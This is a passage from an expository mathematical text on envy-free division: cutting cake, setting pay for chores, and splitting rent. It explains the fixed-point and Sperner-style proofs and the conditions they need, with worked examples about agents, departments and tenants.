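At a cut where the average is the centre, we can write the weights in a table with a row for each agent and a column for each piece. Suppose they are:

| | Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Piece 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Ben | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| Cleo | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |

Each row adds up to 1 because each agent has one unit of weight, and each column adds up to 1 because the average is the centre. A square table of non-negative numbers with this property is called a doubly stochastic matrix.

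By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, which have a single 1 in each row and column and 0 everywhere else. A permutation matrix is just an assignment. The table above is the average of four assignments with equal weights:

| Weight | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Piece 3 |
| ¼ | Piece 2 | Piece 1 | Piece 3 |
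| ¼ | Piece 1 | Piece 3 | Piece 2 |
| ¼ | Piece 2 | Piece 3 | Piece 1 |

To find them, we choose any assignment that uses only positive entries, such as piece 1 for Ana, piece 2 for Ben and piece 3 for Cleo. The smallest of these entries is ¼, so we subtract ¼ from all three. Each row and column now adds up to ¾, and Ben's entry for piece 2 is 0. We repeat this with the remaining numbers. Every round removes at least one positive entry, so the process ends.

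Each round needs an assignment with only positive entries, and Hall's marriage theorem guarantees one. By this theorem, everyone can receive a different acceptable item if and only if, for every k, any k people accept at least k items between them. In our table, a piece is acceptable to an agent if the entry is positive. Any k agents have k units of weight in total, and no piece holds more than one unit, so their weight must be on at least k pieces. The proof of Gale's theorem needs only one such assignment, so it can use Hall's theorem instead of Birkhoff and von Neumann's. Azrieli and Shmaya also use Hall's theorem to obtain an assignment in their theorem on rooms and paid chores.

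### Why the proof still needs a limit

If a piece has positive weight, it is a favourite at some cut less than ε from the chosen one, but it may not be a favourite at the chosen cut itself. This difference can matter, as it does with Alice, Betty and Cem's cake.

Since these agents put numbers on pieces, we can base the weights on value instead of distance. Before dividing by the total, give an agent's best piece 1, a piece worth 0.2 less (or worse) 0, and pieces in between a proportional amount. An empty piece always gets 0, because the best of three pieces is worth at least 1/3. The average is then the centre when the cuts are at about 0.305 and 0.695, and the weights are:

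| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cem | 0.733 | 0.267 | 0 |
| Alice | 0.267 | 0.465 | 0.267 |
| Betty | 0 | 0.267 | 0.733 |

Three assignments use only positive entries. One gives Cem the left piece, Alice the middle and Betty the right, and is envy-free. Another gives Alice the left piece and Cem the middle. Cem would then envy Alice, because he values the left piece at about 0.52 and the middle at 0.39. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem doesn't identify which assignment is envy-free. It guarantees only that nobody envies anyone by as much as 0.2.

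If we reduce the tolerance from 0.2 to 0.1, the average is at the centre when the cuts are at 0.3 and 0.7. Each agent then puts all their weight on one piece, so the only assignment left is the envy-free one.

In general, we let ε shrink to 0 and use the same limit argument as for Sperner's lemma. This gives a single cut and a single assignment. Because the sets Aᵢⱼ are closed, each agent likes their assigned piece at that cut.

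This last step can fail if preferences are not closed. In Gale's cherry example, both agents want the same piece when the cut is at exactly 0.5, but each agent's weights there are ½ and ½ for every ε.

### The proofs of 1980

Stromquist's proof uses sets of cuts instead of averages. For each piece i, let Uᵢ be the set of cuts at which piece i is at least one agent's only favourite. If the sets U₁, …, Uₙ cover the simplex, a version of the KKM theorem for open sets gives a cut that belongs to all of them. At this cut, every piece is some agent's only favourite. No agent can have two only favourites, so the n pieces can go to n different agents.

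These sets don't always cover the simplex, because there may be cuts at which every agent is undecided between two or more pieces. If all the agents are identical, there is always such a cut. But the cuts at which one agent is undecided typically form a region with one dimension less than the simplex, such as a curve in a triangle. Three curves in a triangle usually have no common point, and the same is true of n such regions in an (n − 1)-dimensional simplex. A slight change to the agents' preferences can therefore make the sets cover the simplex, and taking the limit as the change shrinks to zero extends the result to the original preferences.

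Meunier and Su (2018) report in *Multilabeled versions of Sperner's and Fan's lemmas and applications* that Woodall proved a stronger result, in which the cake can be cut without knowing one agent's preferences. Whichever piece that agent takes, the others can each take one of the remaining pieces without envying anyone. This generalises cut and choose, in which the cutter doesn't need to know what the chooser likes. Asada and colleagues later rediscovered the result and proved it much more simply by adapting Gale's averages.

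Panina and Živaljević state the 1980 theorem with the same assumptions as Gale's. The agents in the original papers value a piece by adding up the values of its parts, and they satisfy these assumptions if the whole cake has positive value and no single point does.

### A path or a short proof

The main advantage of Sperner's lemma is its search procedure. The averaging proof shows that h reaches the centre but not where, so it can't be used on its own to find where to cut the cake.

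It is easier to extend, however. McGinnis and Zerbib describe the KKM theorem as a "black box" that can be swapped for a stronger theorem without changing the rest of a proof. They illustrate this with Tibor Gallai's theorem that, in a finite family of closed intervals on a line, the largest number of intervals that don't overlap equals the smallest number of points needed to have at least one in every interval. Their proof treats k − 1 points on the line as cuts in a cake. If no k − 1 points are enough, the KKM theorem gives k intervals that don't overlap. Replacing it with Gale's theorem gives a result about k different families, with one interval from each. Lloyd Shapley's extension of the KKM theorem similarly leads to results about jobs that need several people.

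Asada and colleagues show that the Simmons–Su argument, which uses owners, also proves Gale's theorem, so the two approaches are closer than they appear. They also describe a version of Sperner's lemma by Ravindra Bapat in which every agent labels every point of the grid. We can then match the agents with the corners of some small cell so that no two agents give their own corners the same label. Bapat proved this by following a path, which provides a way to search for the cell without owners.

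Meunier and Su combine the two methods. They extend the agents' labels to a continuous map on a larger shape, made from one simplex for the agents and one for the pieces. They then use the fact that such a map must reach every point if it sends every face into itself. They note that a path-following method can find the cell they need.

### There are always at least two solutions

In *Lower bounds on the number of envy-free divisions*, Jojić, Panina and Živaljević (2025) prove that two or more hungry agents with closed preferences always have at least two envy-free divisions. A division here means a cut and an allocation of the pieces, so two divisions can have the same cut. For example, two agents with the same halfway point can swap pieces.

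The proof that at least two envy-free allocations exist uses Woodall's theorem. If two or more cuts have an envy-free allocation, we are done, so we assume that only one does, and call it p. We first treat agent 1 as secretive. Woodall's theorem gives a cut for which the other agents can share the remaining pieces without envy, whichever piece agent 1 takes. The allocation is envy-free if agent 1 takes a favourite, so this cut must be p. Every other agent must have at least two favourites at p, because agent 1 could take any one of them. We then treat agent 2 as secretive. The cut is again p, where agent 2 has at least two favourites. The others can share the remaining pieces without envy whichever favourite agent 2 takes, which gives two different envy-free allocations.

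Many problems have far more than two solutions. Alice, Betty and Cem have infinitely many, all with the same allocation and different cuts. But for any number of agents, some problems have exactly two. In the three-agent example, agent 1 chooses piece 1 if it is at least nine-tenths of the cake, and otherwise chooses the longer of pieces 2 and 3. Agents 2 and 3 treat pieces 2 and 3, respectively, in the same way. When an agent's own-numbered piece is exactly nine-tenths of the cake, that piece and the longer of the other two are both favourites.

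If one piece is longer than both of the others, two agents want only that piece. If two pieces tie for longest, nobody wants the third. So every agent can get a favourite only if all three pieces have the same length. Agent 1 then likes pieces 2 and 3, agent 2 likes pieces 3 and 1, and agent 3 likes pieces 1 and 2. Agents 1, 2 and 3 can each get a favourite in exactly two ways, by taking pieces 2, 3 and 1 respectively, or pieces 3, 1 and 2.

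Jojić and colleagues show that whenever there are exactly two solutions, both use the same cut, and lines drawn from each agent to each of their favourite pieces form a single ring through all the agents and pieces. In one solution everyone takes the next piece clockwise around the ring, and in the other everyone takes the next piece anticlockwise.

The agents in this example care about the number of a piece as well as what is in it, which is odd behaviour for people eating cake. But there can also be exactly two solutions when three agents simply add up the values of the parts. Stromquist's 2008 impossibility proof uses agents of this kind. At one pair of cuts, they might value the left, middle and right pieces as follows:

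| Agent | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Stromquist chooses the agents' value densities so that no other pair of cuts is envy-free. Agents 1, 2 and 3 can take the left, middle and right pieces respectively, or the middle, right and left.

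## Can pay be set so that each agent prefers a different chore?

The proofs for cakes use nothing about the agents except their favourite sets at each point of the simplex. The same proofs therefore work when the points are pay vectors and the items are chores, as long as the favourite sets meet the same conditions.

Azrieli and Shmaya state these conditions for chores that share a fixed budget B. In the simplest case there are n agents and n chores, and each agent does one chore. The conditions are:

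- At every pay vector, each agent has at least one favourite chore.
- Each agent's preferences are closed.
- No agent ever counts an unpaid chore among their favourites (the unpaid-chore condition).

If all three conditions hold, the budget can be divided so that each agent can do a different chore from their own favourite set. Azrieli and Shmaya prove a more general version, in which a chore may need several people, by converting it into a problem about rent. With one agent per chore we don't need the conversion, because the unpaid-chore condition is the hunger condition with pay in place of cake.

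### A walk round the triangle

Suppose a university department has 300 in pay to divide among running exams, handling admissions and organising a seminar. The table gives each person's cost for each chore, meaning the pay that would just make up for doing it.

| | Exams | Admissions | Seminar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 120 | 40 |
| Ben | 140 | 100 | 50 |
| Cleo | 130 | 110 | 20 |

Each of them wants the chore with the highest pay minus cost, so their preferences are quasi-linear.

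At the corner of the triangle where exams pay 300, all three people want the exams. We now move along the side where the seminar pays nothing, shifting money from exams to admissions. Nobody on this side chooses the seminar, and admissions pay 300 at the next corner, so everyone must switch from exams to admissions on the way. Along the next side, exams pay nothing and people switch from admissions to the seminar. Along the last side, admissions pay nothing and people switch from the seminar back to exams. The table shows the pay at which each person is undecided.

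| | Seminar unpaid | Exams unpaid | Admissions unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Exams 140, admissions 160 | Admissions 190, seminar 110 | Seminar 120, exams 180 |
| Ben | Exams 170, admissions 130 | Admissions 175, seminar 125 | Seminar 105, exams 195 |
| Cleo | Exams 160, admissions 140 | Admissions 195, seminar 105 | Seminar 95, exams 205 |

These choices follow the rules for a Sperner labelling. People with more unusual preferences might switch between chores several times along a side, but they would still choose only between the two chores that pay something there. So the owners' answers on finer and finer grids of pay vectors lead to an envy-free assignment, as they do for cake.

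In this example, one solution is to pay 125 for exams, 125 for admissions and 50 for the seminar. Ana does the exams and gains 25, compared with 5 for admissions and 10 for the seminar. Ben gains 25 from admissions and would at best break even on the other chores. Cleo gains 30 from the seminar, and her next best chore would gain her 15.

### How pay differs from length

Running the exams is the same job whether it pays 50 or 150, but the contents of a piece of cake depend on the cuts. A middle piece of length 0.3 could run from 0.1 to 0.4 or from 0.6 to 0.9, and an agent may value one of these highly and the other not at all.

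Approximate solutions are therefore more useful for pay than for cake, where a small error in the cuts may leave an agent with nothing they value. On the triangular grid with steps of 1, the pay for a chore differs by at most 1 between the corners of a small triangle, so moving from one corner to another changes the gap in pay between two chores by at most 2. If we stop at a fully labelled triangle and use the pay at any of its corners, no quasi-linear agent envies another by more than 2.

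In cake cutting, all three corners of the triangle describe the same division, with one whole cake and two empty pieces, but for chores they are three different situations. A person may be glad to earn 300 for the seminar and miserable earning 300 for the exams. The theorem requires only that agents be hungry at the corners, so this difference doesn't matter until we consider agents who may prefer an empty piece.

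Selfridge's trimming method has no counterpart for pay, because there are no trimmings to share out separately. If the department takes 10 from the pay for exams and gives it to whoever handles admissions, it raises the pay for admissions, which may make someone else want that job. Su makes the same point about rent, which can't be cut up and reassembled because each payment belongs to a particular room.

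Preferences over pay can fail to be closed, as in the cherry example. Suppose two colleagues split 100 in pay between job A and job B, and any job that pays at least 50 comes with a title that both value at 20. Both also consider job A harder, by an amount they value at 5. If A pays more than 50, only A has the title, and both want A. If A pays 50 or less, both want B. Neither colleague is ever indifferent, so no split of the pay lets each take a job they prefer.

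### How large must the budget be?

Azrieli and Shmaya say only that an unpaid chore is unlikely to be anyone's favourite. For quasi-linear agents we can work out when this is true.

Suppose chore k pays nothing. The other n − 1 chores then share the whole budget, so at least one of them, say chore j, pays B/(n − 1) or more. An agent with costs cⱼ and cₖ strictly prefers chore j if

pⱼ − cⱼ > −cₖ, or equivalently pⱼ > cⱼ − cₖ.

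Let D be the largest difference in cost that any agent sees between two chores. If B/(n − 1) is more than D, every agent prefers chore j to the unpaid one. The unpaid-chore condition therefore holds whenever

B > (n − 1)D.

In the department, the largest difference is Cleo's 110 between exams and the seminar, so any budget above 220 is enough.

The exact threshold can be lower than the one the simpler formula gives. An agent will do a chore for nothing only if it is their easiest and no other chore pays more than its extra cost to them over the easiest. The budget can then be no larger than the sum of those extra costs. For Cleo, the exams cost 110 more than the seminar and admissions cost 90 more, a total of 200. The total is 140 each for Ana and Ben, so the condition holds exactly when the budget is above 200. The simpler formula gives the exact threshold if the agent with the largest difference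 finds all the chores except the easiest equally bad.

Alkan, Gale and Demange (1991), in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods and Criteria of Justice*, also consider tasks with compensation from a fixed budget. They prove that efficient, envy-free allocations exist if the sum of money is large enough.

The formula doesn't help with agents whose preferences can't be described by a list of costs. Azrieli and Shmaya give an example about rooms that also works for chores. Suppose first-year and second-year exams are similar jobs with the same pay, and Cleo prefers the seminar to both. The department then moves some money from the first-year exams to admissions. The second-year exams now look better by comparison, and Cleo may choose them over the seminar, even though the pay for the second-year exams and the seminar hasn't changed. The theorem still applies if her preferences are closed and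 she never chooses an unpaid chore, but to check this we would have to ask what she would choose when some chore pays nothing.

### Pleasant chores and small budgets

If someone would happily do a chore for nothing, the theorem no longer applies, but an envy-free assignment may still exist. Suppose two flatmates have 50 to divide between walking the dog and cleaning the oven. One loves the dog and the other is afraid of it. Paying 50 for cleaning the oven and nothing for walking the dog may suit them both.

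Setting the pay is harder if both agents love walking the dog. Suppose each would pay 30 to walk the dog and would need at least 50 to clean the oven. If cleaning the oven pays 50 and walking the dog pays nothing, both prefer the dog, because 50 only makes up for their dislike of cleaning. They are indifferent between the chores only if cleaning the oven pays 80 more than walking the dog. With a budget of 50, this means paying 65 for cleaning the oven and charging 15 for walking the dog.

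The department has the same difficulty if its budget is too small. To find the smallest workable budget, we can use the fact that with quasi-linear agents, every envy-free assignment has the lowest possible total cost. Ünver (2007), in *Market Mechanisms for Fair Allocation of Indivisible Objects and Money*, credits this to Lars-Gunnar Svensson's 1983 work. This is because, at the given pay, each agent does at least as well with their own chore as with the one they would have in any other assignment. When we add this up over all the agents, the total pay is B in both assignments, so no other assignment can have a lower total cost.

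In the department, the cheapest assignment gives Ana the exams, Ben admissions and Cleo the seminar, at a total cost of 220. Every other assignment costs at least 260. Ana won't prefer the seminar if the exams pay at least 60 more, and Ben won't if admissions pay at least 50 more. If the seminar pays nothing, this requires a budget of at least 110.

| Budget | Unpaid-chore condition | Envy-free pay |
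|---|---|---|
| Below 110 | Fails | Only with a charge for the seminar |
| 110 to 200 | Fails | Possible without charging anyone |
| Above 200 | Holds | Every chore pays something |

Quasi-linear agents can always reach an envy-free assignment if negative pay is allowed. Su describes a method for rent in which each housemate puts a fixed sum into a pool, and the money left after paying the rent is returned as rebates attached to the rooms. The same method works for chores. Suppose the department has only 80, and each of the three people adds 50. The budget is then 230, above the threshold, so the theorem applies. One solution pays 100 for exams, 90 for admissions and 40 for the seminar. After subtracting the 50 contributions, Ana gets 50 and Ben gets 40, while Cleo pays 10 to organise the seminar.

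People may not accept such an arrangement. Su doubts that housemates would pay someone to live with them when they could have the extra room instead. Abdulkadiroğlu, Sönmez and Ünver (2002), in *Room Assignment-Rent Division*, give an example where two people each value one room at 15 and the other at 1, and the rent is 10. The only envy-free prices are 12 and −2. They consider such cases unlikely, because two people who both want the same room so much more than the other probably wouldn't rent the house together. This argument seems weaker for chores, since colleagues often can't choose which jobs need doing or whom they share them with.

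### What envy-free pay does not guarantee

The unpaid-chore condition depends on differences between costs, so it can hold even when the pay is far below the costs. Suppose three chores each cost everyone 1,000 and the budget is 3. The condition holds because nobody would choose an unpaid chore when another one pays something. Paying 1 for each chore is envy-free, but it leaves everyone 999 worse off than doing nothing.

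Ünver rules this out with the stronger assumption that the budget is at least as large as each agent's total cost for doing all the chores. Each agent's average pay minus cost across the chores is then at least zero. Their favourite chore is at least as good for them as the average, so nobody loses by taking part. In the department, this requires a budget of at least 290, which is Ben's total and the highest of any agent's. With a budget of 210, the unpaid-chore condition holds, but someone must lose, because the lowest possible total cost of an assignment is 220. Paying 95 for exams, 95 for admissions and 20 for the seminar is envy-free, but it leaves Ana and Ben each 5 worse off than if they hadn't taken part.

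Ana and Ben might refuse these jobs if they could, but the theorem assumes that every chore gets done and that everyone does one. Porter, Shoham and Tennenholtz (*Fair imposition*, 2004) study a related problem in which an authority can force people to do tasks and make payments. They drop the usual requirement that nobody should lose by taking part, and try to limit each person's loss. One of their examples is the US military's use of civilian aircraft, which the government could in principle commandeer but pays for instead.

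The theorem also assumes that we know what the agents want. Usually a range of pay is envy-free, and if the choice within it depends on the preferences agents report, they may have a reason to lie. *Strategy-Proof and Fair Wages* (Svensson, 2004) shows that no rule for setting wages can always avoid envy, spend the whole budget and ensure that agents never gain by lying, all at once.

Efficiency is harder to judge when favourites depend on the whole pay vector. A favourite set compares the chores at one pay vector, so it doesn't show whether the agent would prefer a different vector. Azrieli and Shmaya therefore leave efficiency out of their model. Suppose Ana and Ben share 100, and Ana prefers cleaning while Ben prefers the accounts, both when the jobs pay 80 and 20 and when they pay 50 each. Either split is envy-free. But if both dislike a large pay gap enough to prefer 50 each, the 80–20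 split is inefficient, and we couldn't tell this from their favourite sets.

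## What difference does it make how agents treat a free room?

The ways to split a fixed rent among n rooms form the same simplex as before. But on its boundary at least one room is free, and free rooms attract people, so the labelling rule for cakes and paid chores no longer holds there.

Su took up the problem after a friend, who was moving into a house with several other people, asked whether they could always split the rent so that each of them preferred a different room. Su's rental harmony theorem says that they can if three conditions hold:

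- However they split the rent, each person finds at least one room acceptable. This could fail if the rent were too high for every room.
- Each person's preferences are closed.
- Whenever there is a free room, each person counts a free room among their favourites (the free-room condition, which Su calls "miserly tenants").

### Labels in reverse

As in the proof for cakes, the owner of each grid point labels it with a room they like at those rents. Suppose there are three rooms and the rent is 1,000. At (600, 400, 0) only room 3 is free, so the owner names room 3. The same is true all along the side where room 3 is free, except at its two ends, where two rooms are free and the owner may name either. Every grid point between the ends is therefore labelled 3, which a Sperner labelling doesn't allow anywhere on this side.

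The diagram shows a labelling of this kind. Room 1 costs 1,000 at the bottom left corner, room 2 at the bottom right, and room 3 at the top.

```
            1
          2   1
        2   2   1
      3   3   3   1
```

We can again treat the small triangles as rooms of a house and count the doors, which have label 1 at one end and 2 at the other. The left side has 2s and the right side has 1s, and they meet only at the top, so the only outside door is next to the top corner. A walk that enters through it can't leave the house again, so it must end in a triangle with all three labels. In the diagram, it ends in the fourth triangle it reaches. *Rent division* (Procaccia, Zhao and de Raaij, 2026) uses this argument to prove the theorem for three tenants. Having only one outside door also makes the search simpler than for a cake, where a walk may come back out and we have to start again from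 another door.

Each side needs at least one grid point between its ends. If we don't divide the triangle at all, its corners can have the labels 2, 1 and 1, so no triangle has all three labels.

Su also derives the result from Sperner's lemma itself, by choosing new corners. If we pick a point between the ends of each side, the three points have the labels 1, 2 and 3. The path from the point labelled 2 to the point labelled 1 by way of the top corner has only 1s and 2s on it. The other two paths also have only the labels of their ends. The proof of Sperner's lemma doesn't need the sides to be straight, so we can treat the three points as corners and the bent paths between them as sides, which gives us a Sperner labelling.

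### Scarf's lemma

With four or more rooms, many combinations of rooms can be free at once, so it helps to have a fixed rule for choosing among them. We arrange the rooms in a circle, so that room 1 comes after room n. We label each grid point on the boundary with a free room that is followed by one that is not free, taking the lowest-numbered room if several qualify. Some small cell then has all n labels, by the dual form of Sperner's lemma, which Su credits to the economist Herbert Scarf.

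The owners can follow this rule only if they like every free room, whereas the free-room condition requires only that they like at least one. Azrieli and Shmaya show that the two requirements are equivalent for closed preferences. Suppose the rents are (1000, 0, 0), so that rooms 2 and 3 are free. At (950, 0, 50), (995, 0, 5) and so on, room 2 is the only free room, so it is a favourite. These points converge to (1000, 0, 0), and preferences are closed, so room 2 is a favourite there too. The same argument works for room 3.

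The condition seems strong, because a tenant who meets it must be indifferent between a large bedroom and a cupboard if both are free.

van der Laan, Talman and Yang (2000), in *Existence of Balanced Simplices on Polytopes*, derive the lemmas of Sperner and Scarf from a single theorem. For Scarf's lemma alone, Brouwer's theorem gives a short proof along similar lines.

Let f send each grid point with label i to corner i of the simplex, and extend f to the rest of each cell by averaging. For example, a point halfway between grid points labelled 1 and 2 goes to the point halfway between corners 1 and 2. Then f is continuous, so it has a fixed point x. Let S be the set of labels at the corners of the smallest part of a cell that contains x, which may be a grid point, an edge, a triangle or something larger. The coordinates of f(x) are positive for the rooms in S and zero for the others. Since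 f(x) = x, the rooms in S are exactly those with a positive rent at x.

If S contains all n rooms, we have found a cell with all n labels. Suppose instead that S leaves out some room. That room is free at x. Since x is an average of the corners around it and no rent is negative, the room is also free at each of those corners. These corners are therefore on the boundary, and their labels follow Scarf's rule. Now take any room i in S. At a corner with label i, the next room in the circle is not free, so it isn't free at x either and must also belong to S. Continuing round the circle, we find that S contains every room, a contradiction.

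The same limit argument as for cakes then gives a list of rents at which each tenant can have a different favourite room.

### Would anyone pay for a better room?

Suppose Dana has quasi-linear preferences and values three rooms at 800, 100 and 100. At rents of 600, 400 and 0, she would gain 200 from room 1, lose 300 on room 2 and gain 100 from room 3. She chooses room 1 although room 3 is free, so she doesn't meet the free-room condition.

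Much milder preferences also violate the condition. As Procaccia and colleagues point out, a quasi-linear tenant who values one room above another prefers it to the other room, even when that room is free, as long as its rent is less than the difference in value. If Dana valued the rooms at 340, 330 and 330, she would still choose room 1 at rents of (5, 0, 995). With three or more rooms, such a tenant always violates the condition at some rents, because another room can make up the rest of the total. With two rooms, the room that isn't free costs the whole rent, so the condition fails only if a tenant's values for the two rooms differ by more than the whole rent.

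Azrieli and Shmaya say this is probably their most restrictive assumption. They also show how to impose it artificially, by adding every free room to each tenant's set of favourites. The altered preferences satisfy the theorem's conditions as long as the original ones were closed and each tenant always had a favourite. The rent can then always be split, with no negative rents, so that each tenant gets either a real favourite or a free room. Any tenant who envies another pays no rent.

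### Weaker conditions

Su suggests a weaker condition, under which nobody chooses the most expensive room when another room is free. Tenants may then pay something for a better room. Su calls this version "Miserly Tenants" in a short popular account.

This is enough because we can treat the midpoints of the triangle's sides as new corners. Each new side then runs from one midpoint to another, bending around an old corner. On the side that bends around the corner where room 1 costs 1,000, room 1 is always the most expensive between the endpoints, so nobody names it there. The same holds for rooms 2 and 3 around their corners. At a midpoint, two rooms tie for most expensive, so the owner names the free one. These labels again form a Sperner labelling. With n rooms, the boundary consists of n regions, one for each room that can be the most expensive, and they fit together like the sides of a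 simplex.

When one room is free, the prices of the other n − 1 rooms add up to the whole rent, so the most expensive room costs at least 1/(n − 1) of the rent. Su's condition therefore holds if everyone prefers a free room to any room that costs at least that much. Su notes that it is slightly weaker than the condition Alkan, Demange and Gale used.

The tenant with values of 340, 330 and 330 meets Su's condition when the rent is 1,000, because her values differ by at most 10 and the most expensive room costs at least 500 whenever another room is free. Dana, with values of 800, 100 and 100, does not meet it, because she chooses the most expensive room at prices of (600, 400, 0). She would meet the condition only if the rent were above 1,400, although she values the three rooms at 1,000 in total.

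*Generalized Rental Harmony* (Segal-Halevi, 2022) gives a condition that does cover Dana. There must be some price T such that, whenever one room costs T or more and another costs nothing or less, every tenant has a favourite room that costs less than T. T = 700 works for Dana, because she would gain at most 100 from a room costing 700 or more and at least 100 from a free one. For any group of quasi-linear tenants, T can be the largest difference in value that any of them sees between two rooms, and for tenants who always like a free room, it can be any positive price. The condition covers both kinds of tenant, but it no longer guarantees that every rent is zero or more.

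### Rent as a set of rebates

Segal-Halevi's proof changes rents into shares of a pool of rebates. If the total rent is R, each point of the simplex stands for the rents

priceⱼ = T − (Tn − R)xⱼ.

This is Su's pool of rebates, to which each tenant contributes T. After the rent R is paid, Tn − R is left for rebates, and xⱼ is room j's share of it. The rents add up to Tn − (Tn − R) = R. A room with no rebate costs T and corresponds to an unpaid chore or an empty piece of cake.

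For this to work, T must be at least R. We can always choose T that large, because if a price is too high, so is any higher price. If some room has no rebate, the other n − 1 rooms share all the rebates, so one of them gets at least (Tn − R)/(n − 1). Its rent is then at most (R − T)/(n − 1), which is zero or less. Since one room costs T and another costs nothing or less, Segal-Halevi's condition lets the owner of the point name a room that costs less than T, and so has a rebate. This is the rule for a Sperner labelling, so an envy-free assignment exists by the same argument as for paid chores.

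For Dana's house, with R = 1,000 and T = 1,000, the rebates add up to 2,000.

| Shares | Rebates | Rents | Dana's favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2,000, 0, 0 | −1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | Room 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0, 2,000, 0 | 1,000, −1,000, 1,000 | Room 2 |
| (½, ½, 0) | 1,000, 1,000, 0 | 0, 0, 1,000 | Room 1 |
| (0, ½, ½) | 0, 1,000, 1,000 | 1,000, 0, 0 | Rooms 2 and 3 |
| (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 400, 600, 1,000 | 600, 400, 0 | Room 1 |

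Dana never chooses a room without a rebate. The rents (600, 400, 0) were a problem on the edge of the old triangle, but they are inside the new one, where owners can name any room.

If we kept T = 700, the point (0, ½, ½) would stand for rents of (700, 150, 150). No room is free at those rents, so Segal-Halevi's condition doesn't apply, and Dana chooses room 1, which has no rebate.

### Pay as a set of rents

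Azrieli and Shmaya go in the other direction and deduce their theorem about paid chores from their theorem about rooms. With the budget and the rent both equal to 1, they send a pay vector x to the rents

priceⱼ = (1 − xⱼ)/(n − 1).

This is the rebate formula with R = 1 and T = 1/(n − 1). For three chores, pay of 60, 150 and 90 becomes rent of 120, 75 and 105, and both add up to 300. With the same total, an unpaid chore becomes a room that costs 150.

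Rents obtained in this way are at most half of the total, so the pay vectors fill only a smaller triangle, whose corners are the midpoints of the original sides. Azrieli and Shmaya have to invent preferences for the points outside it, where they let every agent like exactly the rooms that cost 1/n of the rent or less. On the edge of the small triangle, the agents like both these rooms and the chores they really like at the corresponding pay. The combined preferences are closed and satisfy the free-room condition, so rental harmony gives an envy-free assignment.

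That assignment must be inside the small triangle. Outside it, some room costs more than 1/(n − 1) of the rent, and nobody wants that room. On the edge, some chore is unpaid. Nobody wants that chore under the real preferences, and its price of 1/(n − 1) is too high under the invented ones. All the preferences inside the triangle are real, and we can convert the rents back into pay.

In the rebate conversion, raising a room's rebate by 10 lowers its rent by 10, so tenants could use the arrangement. In Azrieli and Shmaya's conversion with three chores, raising a chore's pay by 10 lowers the rent by only 5. The agents' favourites therefore have to be determined from the original pay, because someone who compared costs with the converted figures might choose differently.

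### Prices without a fixed total

In Gale's exchange economy, the prices don't have to add up to a fixed total. The objects might be houses, or jobs that employers want to fill. A trader who owns nothing gets a dummy object that is worthless to everybody, so there are as many objects as traders.

Gale assumes that preferences are closed, that there is a maximum price M at which no trader will buy, and that each trader wants some object whenever at least one is free. Then there are prices, with at least one object free, at which each trader can have a different object that they want. A trader doesn't have to like the free object, but its presence ensures that there is something worth taking, since accepting an object that costs nothing can't make a trader worse off.

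To turn a list of prices into a point of the simplex, Gale divides the gaps between them among the houses. Suppose the maximum, M, is 100 and three houses cost 60, 30 and 0. All three share the gap of 40 between M and the highest price, so each gets 13⅓. The two cheaper houses share the next gap of 30, and the free house gets all of the last gap of 30. The houses' totals are 13⅓, 28⅓ and 58⅓, which add up to 100. If the most expensive house cost 100, it would get nothing, like an empty piece of cake.

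Gale remarks that closedness is a more restrictive condition than it seems. Suppose a buyer has exactly 50 and would gladly spend it all on a certain house. At prices of 51, 50.1 and 50.01, the buyer must settle for a free object. At 50, the buyer strictly prefers the house, so the free object is not a favourite at the limit and closedness fails. A tenant with a firm spending limit can violate the rental harmony theorem's conditions in the same way.

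### Where negative rents come from

Quasi-linear tenants still prefer the same rooms if every room's price goes up or down by the same amount. We can therefore start with envy-free prices like Gale's, where the cheapest room is free, and shift them all equally until they add up to the total rent. If they initially add up to more than the total rent, the shift lowers every price and makes the cheapest room's price negative.

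Suppose three tenants all have Dana's values of 800, 100 and 100. Since their values are identical, they can avoid envy only if everyone is indifferent between the rooms, so room 1 must cost 700 more than each of the others. With one room free, the prices are 700, 0 and 0.

| Total rent | Envy-free rents | Su's weaker condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 1,000, 300, 300 | Holds |
| 1,000 | 800, 100, 100 | Fails |
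| 700 | 700, 0, 0 | Fails |
| 400 | 600, −100, −100 | Fails |

When the rent is 400, the rooms differ in value by more than the entire rent. Even if the person in room 1 pays all of it, the others are still envious, so that person has to pay them as well.

These numbers support Su's doubt that housemates would accept such an arrangement. The person in room 1 pays 600 for a house that costs 400. Without the other two, this person would save 200 and have the whole house. In general, if one tenant has a negative rent, the others together pay more than the full rent and would save money by leaving that tenant out.

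Under Azrieli and Shmaya's altered preferences, the person in room 1 of the same house instead pays the full 400, and the other two live there for free but still wish they had room 1. No split of the rent in this case avoids both envy and a negative rent, so the tenants have to choose between some envy and a negative rent.

### When is more money always better?

Economists had already proved that envy-free assignments exist for agents with more ordinary preferences. Svensson (1983), in *Large Indivisibles*, proved that fair allocations exist when each individual receives one indivisible object and some of a fixed amount of a divisible good. Alkan and colleagues proved their result for large enough budgets with an elementary constrained-optimisation argument.

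Velez (2016), in *Fairness and externalities*, compares the assumptions behind these results. The earlier work assumes that agents care only about their own object and their own money, and that more money always makes them better off. These assumptions rule out the car buyer who reacts to the price of a model he isn't buying and Gale's trader who takes a high price as a sign of quality. The rental harmony theorem allows for both.

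Velez drops the requirement that more money is always better and lets agents care about what others receive. An employee may, for instance, dislike large differences in pay. Velez instead uses a compensation assumption, under which an agent who receives no money must be at least as happy to change places with some agent who does. This resembles the unpaid-chore condition, but allows the agent to be indifferent between an unpaid chore and a paid one.

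Only n − 1 of the n agents have to meet the compensation assumption. With two agents, this follows from cut and choose. If Ana meets the assumption, she can divide the pay so that she is indifferent between the two chores. Ben then takes whichever he prefers, and this works even if he would have been happy to do one of them for nothing.

### Is any of these conditions necessary?

Every result in the table also assumes closed preferences.

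| Assumption | Setting | What it rules out | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone likes a free room whenever there is one | Fixed rent | Paying extra for a better room while another is free | An envy-free assignment with no negative rents |
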